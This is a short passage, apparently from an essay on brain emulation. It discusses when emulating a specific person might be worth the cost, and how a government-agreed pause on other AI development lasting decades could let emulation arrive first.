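An emulation could still be worth the money to someone who wanted a particular person's memories or judgement rather than general intelligence. It could also come first if governments agreed to halt other AI development for long enough. The halt might have to last decades, because researchers would have to do the proofreading and find the learning rules without more advanced AI.
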